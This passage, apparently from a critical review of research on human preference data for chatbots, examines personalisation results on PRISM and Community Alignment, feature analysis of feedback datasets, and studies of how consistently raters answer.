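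Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, using participants with a balanced set of conversations. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, the smallest Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. But they found that rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people were very noisy, with the top ten models finishing close together. Shuffling the region labels among participants would show how many of the regional shifts are larger than expected by chance.

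In the American sample, even the most popular model was the top choice in only 45% of the opening turns where it appeared. Kirk and colleagues take this as a reason not to expect one model to suit everybody. But people with identical tastes could produce the same figure, because a model that is best on average will still answer many prompts worse than one of its three rivals.

Participants' stated preferences were a weak guide to their ratings. Nearly everyone said that facts, fluency and helpfulness mattered, but opinions on whether a chatbot should reflect the user's values varied widely around the middle of the scale. Participants' survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. *Drift* (2025), which describes a method for personalising chatbots, likewise warns that a PRISM profile may not match the preferences a person used when rating.

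### Personalised models on PRISM

Li and colleagues, who gave each summary worker a learned vector, applied the same idea to PRISM. They trained chatbots from Llama 3 8B with personalised direct preference optimisation and compared them with a chatbot trained in the standard way. All the chatbots received the participants' written profiles, so any advantage of the personalised ones should come from preferences the profiles left out. For each comparison, GPT-4o played the user, with access to that person's profile, feedback and other ratings, and chose the better response.

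The personalised chatbots won between 62% and 66% of 76 comparisons against the standard one. But Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two evenly matched chatbots can both score above 50%. If GPT-4o had called a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, the personalised and standard chatbots would each have scored 60%. The margin of error on 76 comparisons is also about 11 points.

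Half of the 20 test users were not in the training data, so the chatbots had no personal vector for them. Li and colleagues do not report results separately for known and new users. A version that used learned vectors without the written profiles won 51% on the same users, but 65% in a test with 70 users. The larger test is better evidence that this version beats standard training, though it has the same problem with ties. Neither test measured whether knowing the person helps predict that person's actual choices.

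Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether knowing who the rater is improves prediction in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They selected 723 PRISM users and kept only prompts that seemed open to personal taste and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. They also included 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. In their method, a language model guesses why a user made earlier choices, then writes a short description of the user, called a persona.

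The table shows the share of PRISM choices that each method predicted correctly. VPL and PAL are the methods that use latent vectors and prototypes.

| Method | Information about the rater | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | None | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Language model as judge | Demographic profile | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| PAL | Earlier choices | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| VPL | Earlier choices | 58.3% | 58.2% |
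| Ordinary reward model | None | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with personas | Description inferred from earlier choices | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The ordinary reward model beat both VPL and PAL by several points, but the comparison isn't fair because Ryan and colleagues trained the ordinary model on the full datasets, including data they had filtered out of the benchmark. The last two rows allow a fairer comparison. Adding personas lowered accuracy slightly with both models in the table and raised it by half a point with a 70-billion-parameter model. The margins of error are about 1.7 points. The results on Chatbot Arena were similar.

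Personal information helped more when a language model acted as the judge without any training on the dataset. Showing the 70-billion-parameter judge some of a user's earlier choices raised its accuracy on PRISM from 54.4% to 57.8%. But those choices could have taught it what PRISM participants like in general. Showing it another user's choices instead would have tested this.

Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether each persona matched what its own user, or a random user, had said they wanted from a chatbot. Personas from the largest model matched their own user 56% of the time and a random user about 47%. The personas therefore contain some personal information, but too little to measurably improve the ordinary reward model.

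PRISM has little data on each participant's preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) kept only the 1,287 participants with at least six dialogues, and they averaged about six each. Each worker who compared summaries in the same study had thousands of labeled pairs. The median PRISM participant contributed 19 comparisons. With that many, an estimate that someone chooses the longer answer half the time has a margin of error of about 22 points. *Drift* treats PRISM only as a qualitative benchmark because no participant has more than 50 usable examples. *EXACT* (2026) nevertheless trained a separate reward model for each of ten participants, using about 20 pairs per person, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 59% across three base models.

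Another problem is that PRISM participants did not rate the same items. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compares people on the same item, so it could not use the original PRISM data directly.

### Were the responses too alike?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that earlier datasets could not reveal many differences between people because the model responses were too similar. They first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four responses to each.

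Three of the responses were written to differ in values. On most prompts, two leaned in opposite directions on a particular dimension and the third was balanced. The two main dimensions came from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The fourth response was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

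Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged the scores for each person. People varied widely within each of the five countries, but the countries looked much alike, perhaps because the everyday prompts avoided politics. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expression side and covered only 41% of the human scores.

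Some of the variation between people is probably noise. Each person saw about seven prompts per dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided, and the main analysis excluded choices of the default response. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, which leaves about three scored choices per dimension. If everybody picked at random among the other three responses, their averages over three choices would have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's score averaged many more prompts, so scores would vary less between models than between people in any case. Noise doesn't explain why the models all leaned in the same direction.

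The share choosing the default response varied much more between countries than the value scores did, ranging from 61% in the United States to 35% in India. Differences in national taste or translation quality could explain this.

To test whether similar responses prevent learning, Zhang and colleagues built three versions of PRISM. The first had responses sampled independently from one model, and the second had PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For the third, they asked one model to write four responses at once, representing diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely. GPT-4o then labeled every set of responses according to one of the four values, and the researchers trained chatbots on the labels.

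The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that a trained chatbot expressed the intended value better than the original chatbot. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B trained with direct preference optimisation, and 50% means no change.

| Intended value | One model, independent samples | PRISM's original responses | One model, deliberately diverse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular and rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
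| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The raters in this experiment are constructed users who follow a known rule. The experiment shows that even a consistent taste for traditional values would be hard to learn from PRISM's responses, so PRISM's small gains from personalisation are weak evidence that its participants agree. The experiment is not evidence that they disagree, because none of its labels came from people.

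### What Community Alignment collected

Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment using deliberately diverse responses. Its 3,603 raters came from the same five countries. A data-labeling company recruited them in 2025, and they were told to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. In the first turn of a conversation, raters chose among three diverse responses and a default one. In later turns, they chose among four diverse responses.

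| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Several raters on the same prompt | Rarely | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Source of the responses | 21 models, sampled independently | One model, asked for diverse values |

Raters completed ten training tasks, some of which included an obviously wrong choice to check attention. The researchers removed more than 350 people for repeated poor work. Auditors also read raters' written reasons for their choices. These had to be in English, so the sample excludes people who don't speak it.

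The two datasets differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to isolate the effect of the responses. If raters disagreed more in Community Alignment, the cause could be the responses, how the raters were recruited or the languages. A cleaner test would have the same people judge both independent and diverse responses to the same prompts.

### Naming the features that predict choices

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method that describes in words what separates chosen responses from rejected ones. An ordinary reward model can predict a choice without showing why it was made.

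WIMHF first converts each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses data through a few active features at a time, learns 32 features from these differences, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues keep only descriptions that a second language model can apply to new pairs with significant success. A regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

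The WIMHF paper applies its method to seven datasets: HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, votes from Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena), the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the training mixture Tulu 3, and a collection of Reddit comments. In the Reddit collection, a comment counts as preferred if it had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as its rival. This collection is separate from the Reddit summaries that OpenAI's workers compared.

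| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |
| Reddit comments | Gives anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
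| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 points |

To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same general features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but in PRISM it lowered a response's chance of winning more than any other feature they compared.

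These reversals don't show that Reddit users and paid raters are different types of people. The same person might upvote a joke on Reddit but pick the serious answer when paid to judge a chatbot. The datasets also differ in their prompts, and people wrote the Reddit comments while language models wrote most of the other responses. WIMHF uses only the responses, so it cannot distinguish a dislike of jokes from a dislike of jokes in answer to serious questions.

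If a developer pools these datasets and discards the source of each record, the source becomes hidden context. But this split is known, so the developer can avoid the problem by keeping the dataset's name as an input or by not mixing the data.

The feature names can also mislead. They make Community Alignment's raters seem hostile to environmental sustainability, although about three-quarters of them described their politics as centre or left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. In some datasets, the features also predict choices much less well than a trained reward model does. Their AUROC was 0.59 in HH-RLHF, compared with 0.79 for the reward model, but the gap was smaller in PRISM, at 0.67 compared with 0.72.

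Still, the features often match the reasons people give. In Community Alignment, 60% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

### Which preferences vary between raters

Community Alignment has enough choices per person for Movva and colleagues to estimate a separate weight for each rater on each feature. Their model assumes these weights are normally distributed. The mean is the average taste, and the standard deviation measures how much raters differ, after allowing for the imprecision of each person's estimate. They analysed only the English-language data.

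Raters differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation was 0.42. If one response is a standard deviation more paragraph-like than another and otherwise equal, a rater with the average weight chooses it 41% of the time. A rater whose weight is one standard deviation above the average chooses it 51% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below chooses it 31% of the time. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs.

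No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. The features with the next-highest standard deviations included environmental sustainability and cultural or spiritual reflections, so raters varied about half as much on these value-laden features as on formatting, even though the responses were designed to differ in values. Similarly, *Diverging Preferences* found length and format among the most common apparent causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

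When Movva and colleagues randomly split the most active raters into two halves, the features that varied most in one half also tended to vary most in the other (rank correlation 0.77). Since each person's weight comes from many choices, random clicking is unlikely to explain the variation. The data do not show whether someone who prefers paragraphs one month would still prefer them the next.

To measure the gain in prediction, they fitted a general model to the less active half of the raters. For each of the more active raters, they then adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations. Predictions on the person's other conversations improved as more conversations were used, by up to 1.1% at 16. Part of this gain could come from a difference between the two groups of raters, which a single new weight shared by all the more active raters would also capture.

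Even if the difference is real, we would expect only a small gain. In the earlier example of two responses one standard deviation apart on this feature and otherwise equal, the general model always predicts the list. A typical member of the 18% who prefer paragraphs would choose the list about 44% of the time, so switching the prediction for that person raises accuracy by about 12 points. Averaged over all raters, the gain is about 2 points. It is larger for pairs that differ more in format and zero for pairs with the same format. A null result for personalisation, such as the one on PRISM, is therefore compatible with differences in taste this large.

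Movva and colleagues also tested whether the weights varied with raters' backgrounds, and found 17 significant differences after correcting for the number of features. The weight on paragraphs varied with age, gender and education, and the weight on spiritual reflections varied with politics. But like the PluriHarms regressions, theirs have no term for the individual rater, so a few very active raters could make men and women look different by chance. Shuffling the profiles among the raters would show how many of the 17 differences remain significant.

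## Do raters give the same answer twice?

Raters often change their answers, but there is little good evidence about how often. In the cleanest test on chatbot responses, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues reported large swings in PRISM and PluriHarms raters' scores, but most of the scores they compared were for similar items, and few were certainly for the same item rated twice.

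### Why an answer might not be a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They borrow several explanations from survey research and psychology. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea in 1964, after finding that people's answers to many policy questions hardly correlated with their own answers at another time. A *constructed preference* is a judgement someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For instance, people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although they mean the same thing. A *measurement artefact* comes from the task itself, as when a rater misreads the scale.

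Non-attitudes and constructed preferences both count as hidden context, but they make the same rater's answers vary, so a developer who built a separate model for each rater would be fitting noise.

### Two very different counts for PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in pairs of items that the same person had rated and whose prompts had nearly the same meaning, according to a language model's numerical representations of the text. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

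The 15-point threshold was chosen because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. If the shifts were noise that follows a bell curve, about 32% would exceed one standard deviation, so rates of 20% or 36% are not surprising in themselves. It is also unsurprising that 91% of PluriHarms raters had at least one inconsistent pair. Each rater had about seven pairs, so if each pair had a 36% chance of being inconsistent, about 95% of raters would have at least one.

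Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. That figure comes from a robustness check on a pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. It can't come from the 683 pairs, because only 27% of the raters in that smaller pool had any gap of 15 points or more, so the median rater's rate there was zero.

PRISM's design suggests that the larger pool may consist mostly of pairs of answers to the same opening prompt. Four models' answers to one prompt make six such pairs, so the 8,011 conversations could supply up to about 48,000. If these make up most of the pool, the 54.9% mainly reflects people scoring one answer well above another, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to do.

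The smaller pool has the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. So more than half of the "inconsistencies" were different scores for different replies.

### The 44 identical items in PRISM

After also requiring that the same model had written both replies, Ghafouri and colleagues were left with 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. In one case, a rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and 54.

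They read the cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as measurement artefacts. In one artefact, the chatbot merely repeated the user's words, and the rater scored this failure 1 once and 47 another time. They judged the remaining case to be a real but unsettled preference. In that case, the rater gave scores of 63 and 85 to a chatbot's agreement with a political statement about insurrection.

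These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and did not report how many identical items received similar scores. The 683 pairs include at most 591 identical items, so these 44 could be anywhere from 7% to 100% of the identical items.

The classification is also less informative than it looks. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that their categories capture something real. But they used the type of content to help choose the category. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so an unstable score for a greeting was almost bound to be classified as a non-attitude. Greetings are probably over-represented too, because a model is much more likely to write the same reply twice to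 "Hello" than to a question about abortion.

In some of the 44 cases, the participant may have scored the two identical replies side by side. The model offered two replies at once in later turns, and it could have written the same text twice. Several of the published examples look like later turns, such as one in which the user thanks the chatbot for its advice. Someone who gave those identical replies 100 and 50 may have thought that one of them had to win, or may have moved only one slider. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which would fit an untouched slider if it started in the middle.

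The "Hello" case is safer because each model gave only one reply in an opening turn and two in a later turn, so three scores for one model's reply must come from at least two turns. But three scores make three pairs, so this one rater probably supplied three of the 44 cases.

The scale may also have added noise. Participants never saw the numbers behind the slider, so they couldn't deliberately repeat an earlier score. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring on a slider is harder than choosing between two replies and makes each person's ratings noisier.

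### The seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher decided which prompt in each pair, if either, should seem more harmful. In the table, a rater counts as strongly inconsistent if their scores for two "equal" prompts differ by more than 30 points, or if they score the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

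| Subject of the prompts | How they differ | More harmful | Average scores | Strongly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Executives in general, or the chief executive | Equal | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | Professional framing | Equal | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | Technical wording | Equal | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
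| Gaining a child's trust online | Under 12, or 14 to 16 | First | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3.0% |
| School records | Grades, or personal details | Second | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7.4% |
| Cruelty to a stray cat | Less or more graphic | Second | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10.0% |
| Objects used for self-injury | With or without a stated wish to avoid the risk | Second | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11.2% |

Altogether, 78 of the 673 pairs of scores (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. This is a fairer figure than 35.7% (240 pairs of scores), which also counts gaps that the researchers considered correct. About 106 of those 240 were on the four pairs with an expected direction and differed by more than 15 points in that direction.

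The paper gives two conflicting rules for judging consistency on these four pairs. In the main text, a gap in the expected direction is consistent if it is 15 points or less, but in the appendix it is consistent only if it is more than 15. The published figures fit only the appendix's rule. On the prompts about gaining a child's trust, 79.8% of raters fall into the middle category, "marginal". Under the main text's rule, each of them would have scored the first prompt 16 to 30 points higher, and the average gap could not be as small as 6 points. So "marginal" here means that a rater gave the two prompts nearly the same score, which is hardly evidence of instability.

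The reactor pair is the strongest evidence that wording matters. The version that mentioned ignoring alarms scored 15 points higher on average than the one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the two prompts 100 and 0, but the difference in averages is better evidence, because careless errors would mostly cancel and leave the averages close, as they are for the prompts about weaknesses in an app.

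This may not be an effect of wording alone, because the two requests may not be equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly and the other how to maximise power output, and a layperson might reasonably find the second less alarming. Li and colleagues, who built PluriHarms, allowed up to two of the 11 versions of a prompt into the final set, so two prompts with similar meanings may be versions they intended to differ in harm.

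Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people on two reworded pairs. The average score shifted by 17.7 points across the pairs, and two participants (13%) had a gap of 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile because the reported spread implies a shift of at least 25 points on one pair. That would require both of those participants to move almost the whole length of the scale and nearly everyone else to move almost 15 points.

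### Could it just be carelessness?

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the PluriHarms data exclude people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters scored clear-cut prompts sensibly. They argue that inattention would affect the clear prompts as well as the reworded ones. But carelessness would also show up mostly on the harder prompts, because a distracted rater can see at a glance that a question about bankers' degrees is harmless, while the reactor prompts need careful reading. For PRISM, they point to the link between generic content and non-attitudes, but that link largely follows from how they coded the data.

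Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to another objection, that a richer model of noise could account for these problems. Ordinary reward modelling assumes that errors are random and cancel out when a developer pools many judgements. They answer that the errors they describe follow features of the text or the task, so a noise model would have to represent those features explicitly. In the reactor pair, for example, adding raters would make the estimate of the 15-point gap more precise but would not remove the gap.

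### Do consistent raters see more harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether unstable answers change the labels a developer ends up with. They report that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored harm 13.2 points higher than the other half, and that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. Neither result uses the seven pairs. Both depend on an "inconsistency ratio", which they calculated after three language models had sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or child harm:

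ratio = (variance of a rater's scores within one theme) / (average variance of equally many of that rater's scores, drawn at random)

They read a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. But no rater scored the same prompt twice. The prompts within a theme also range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater should score them differently.

The ratio also tends to favour strict raters. Suppose a strict rater scores the five prompts in a theme 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a lenient rater scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Apart from the strict rater's ties, they rank the prompts in the same order, but the variances are 20 and 1,000. Dividing by each rater's baseline partly corrects for this, because a strict rater's scores may vary less everywhere. The correction fails if the strict rater scored harmless prompts in other themes near zero, because the baseline is then large and the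 ratio tiny.

The ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with a rater's average harm score, and this ceiling effect could explain some or all of that correlation. A researcher could test this by simulating raters who rank the prompts in the same order and differ only in strictness. In Ghafouri and colleagues' regression, differences between themes account for about half of the ratio's variation, and differences between raters account for only about 11%.

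The flipped labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the majority label changed on 17 prompts when the simulation drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when it drew only from the inconsistent half. Keeping only the consistent raters therefore flipped the labels of 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. The published 18.6% probably combines the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

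Any split of the raters into a stricter and a more lenient half would flip some labels, especially in a dataset with so many borderline prompts. To show that consistency matters, the researchers would need to compare the flips from their own split with those from random halves and from halves split by strictness alone. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### What a repeat cannot catch

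Two raters who consistently interpret "helpful" differently would both pass a consistency check, because it compares each rater only with herself. Their disagreement would then look like a lasting difference in preference.

A researcher could look for such differences by interviewing raters about how they understood the task, or by asking them about narrower qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. If the two raters agreed on each quality but still disagreed on "helpful", they would have understood the word differently or weighed the qualities differently.

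A repeat check also needs enough repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If someone gives the same answer on 70% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but not to rank ordinary raters by reliability.

### One shared preference, unequal reliability

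Disagreement between raters could also arise if everyone had the same preferences but some people judged more carefully than others. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed a method for this case. It gives each item one score that all workers share and gives each worker a reliability, β, between −1 and 1:

P(worker prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β × (score of A − score of B)))

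With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If A's score is 2 points higher than B's, a worker with β = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks at random. A worker with β = −1, whom Shejole and colleagues call adversarial, chooses A 12% of the time.

The method estimates scores and reliabilities together. It starts with a guess at both and gives each comparison a weight, κ, which is 1/4 when the current guess favours neither item and falls as the guess becomes more confident. It then updates each worker's reliability:

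β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²)

Here d is the current score of the item the worker chose minus the score of the other. Suppose a worker judges four pairs with score gaps of 1 and chooses the higher-scoring item three times. The values of d add up to 2, and if every κ is 1/4, the new β is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. If the worker had chosen the higher-scoring item only twice, β would be 0. The method then recalculates all the scores, giving less influence to workers with β near 0, and repeats the cycle until the estimates settle.

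Shejole and colleagues tested this on two collections of real judgements, neither involving chatbots. In one, 4,091 workers compared photographs of faces and chose the older person. In the other, 624 workers chose the harder of two reading passages. The table shows how often each method ordered two items correctly, based on people's real ages and the passages' official reading levels. Crowd-BT is an earlier method that assumes each worker follows the shared scores on some comparisons and reverses them on the rest.

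| Method | Ages of faces | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all workers equal | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modelling each worker's reliability added 0.2 points on faces and between 1.5 and 2 points on passages. The gain on faces was small because the dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed questions with obvious answers. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data, until they made up as much as 44% of all workers, the ordinary model got much worse, but the methods that modelled reliability held up well.

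Both tasks have a correct answer, so a worker who often disagrees with the rest is probably making mistakes. A choice between chatbot responses may have no correct answer, and the formula is the same as the one for a rater with a personal weight on formality, so a negative β could equally mean that the rater sincerely has the opposite taste.

The data alone can't identify which group of raters is adversarial, because reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the predictions unchanged. A reliability model therefore has to assume something about the raters, for example that most of them are honest. If 30% of raters sincerely preferred short answers and the rest preferred long ones, the model could label the 30% as adversaries and learn that long answers are better.

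Asking the same question twice would help separate careless raters from raters with unusual tastes. With a score gap of 2, a rater with β = 0.5 would give the same answer both times about 61% of the time. Raters with β = 1 and β = −1 would both do so about 79% of the time.

### Which datasets have true repeats

PRISM's repeats are accidental, and PluriHarms has none. The clearest retest comes from a newer dataset, described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). For that dataset, 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model wrote one reply in each pair with access to notes about the person and the other without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

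The raters preferred the same reply in 51 of the 75 cases, or 68%. They chose the same reply again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first rated it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had rated it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could be due to chance. The 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points. The researchers then trained and tested their model only on the stronger preferences.

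If people have a lasting favourite in every pair and always pick it with the same probability, 68% agreement between their first and second answers implies that this probability is 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that knew everyone's lasting favourites would then predict only about 80% of their choices. Two people with identical tastes who were as inconsistent as these participants would disagree on 32% of pairs, slightly more than the 28% disagreement between OpenAI's summary workers. The tasks differ, and those workers had much more training, but noise on this scale could account for a large part of the disagreement in preference data.

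These repeats cannot show how much disagreement persists between people, because each participant judged replies to their own questions and no two people judged the same pair. The calculation by Saravanan and colleagues requires data on disagreement between raters as well as within them. The 13 DICES raters who worked on both passes over the same conversations might provide that data.
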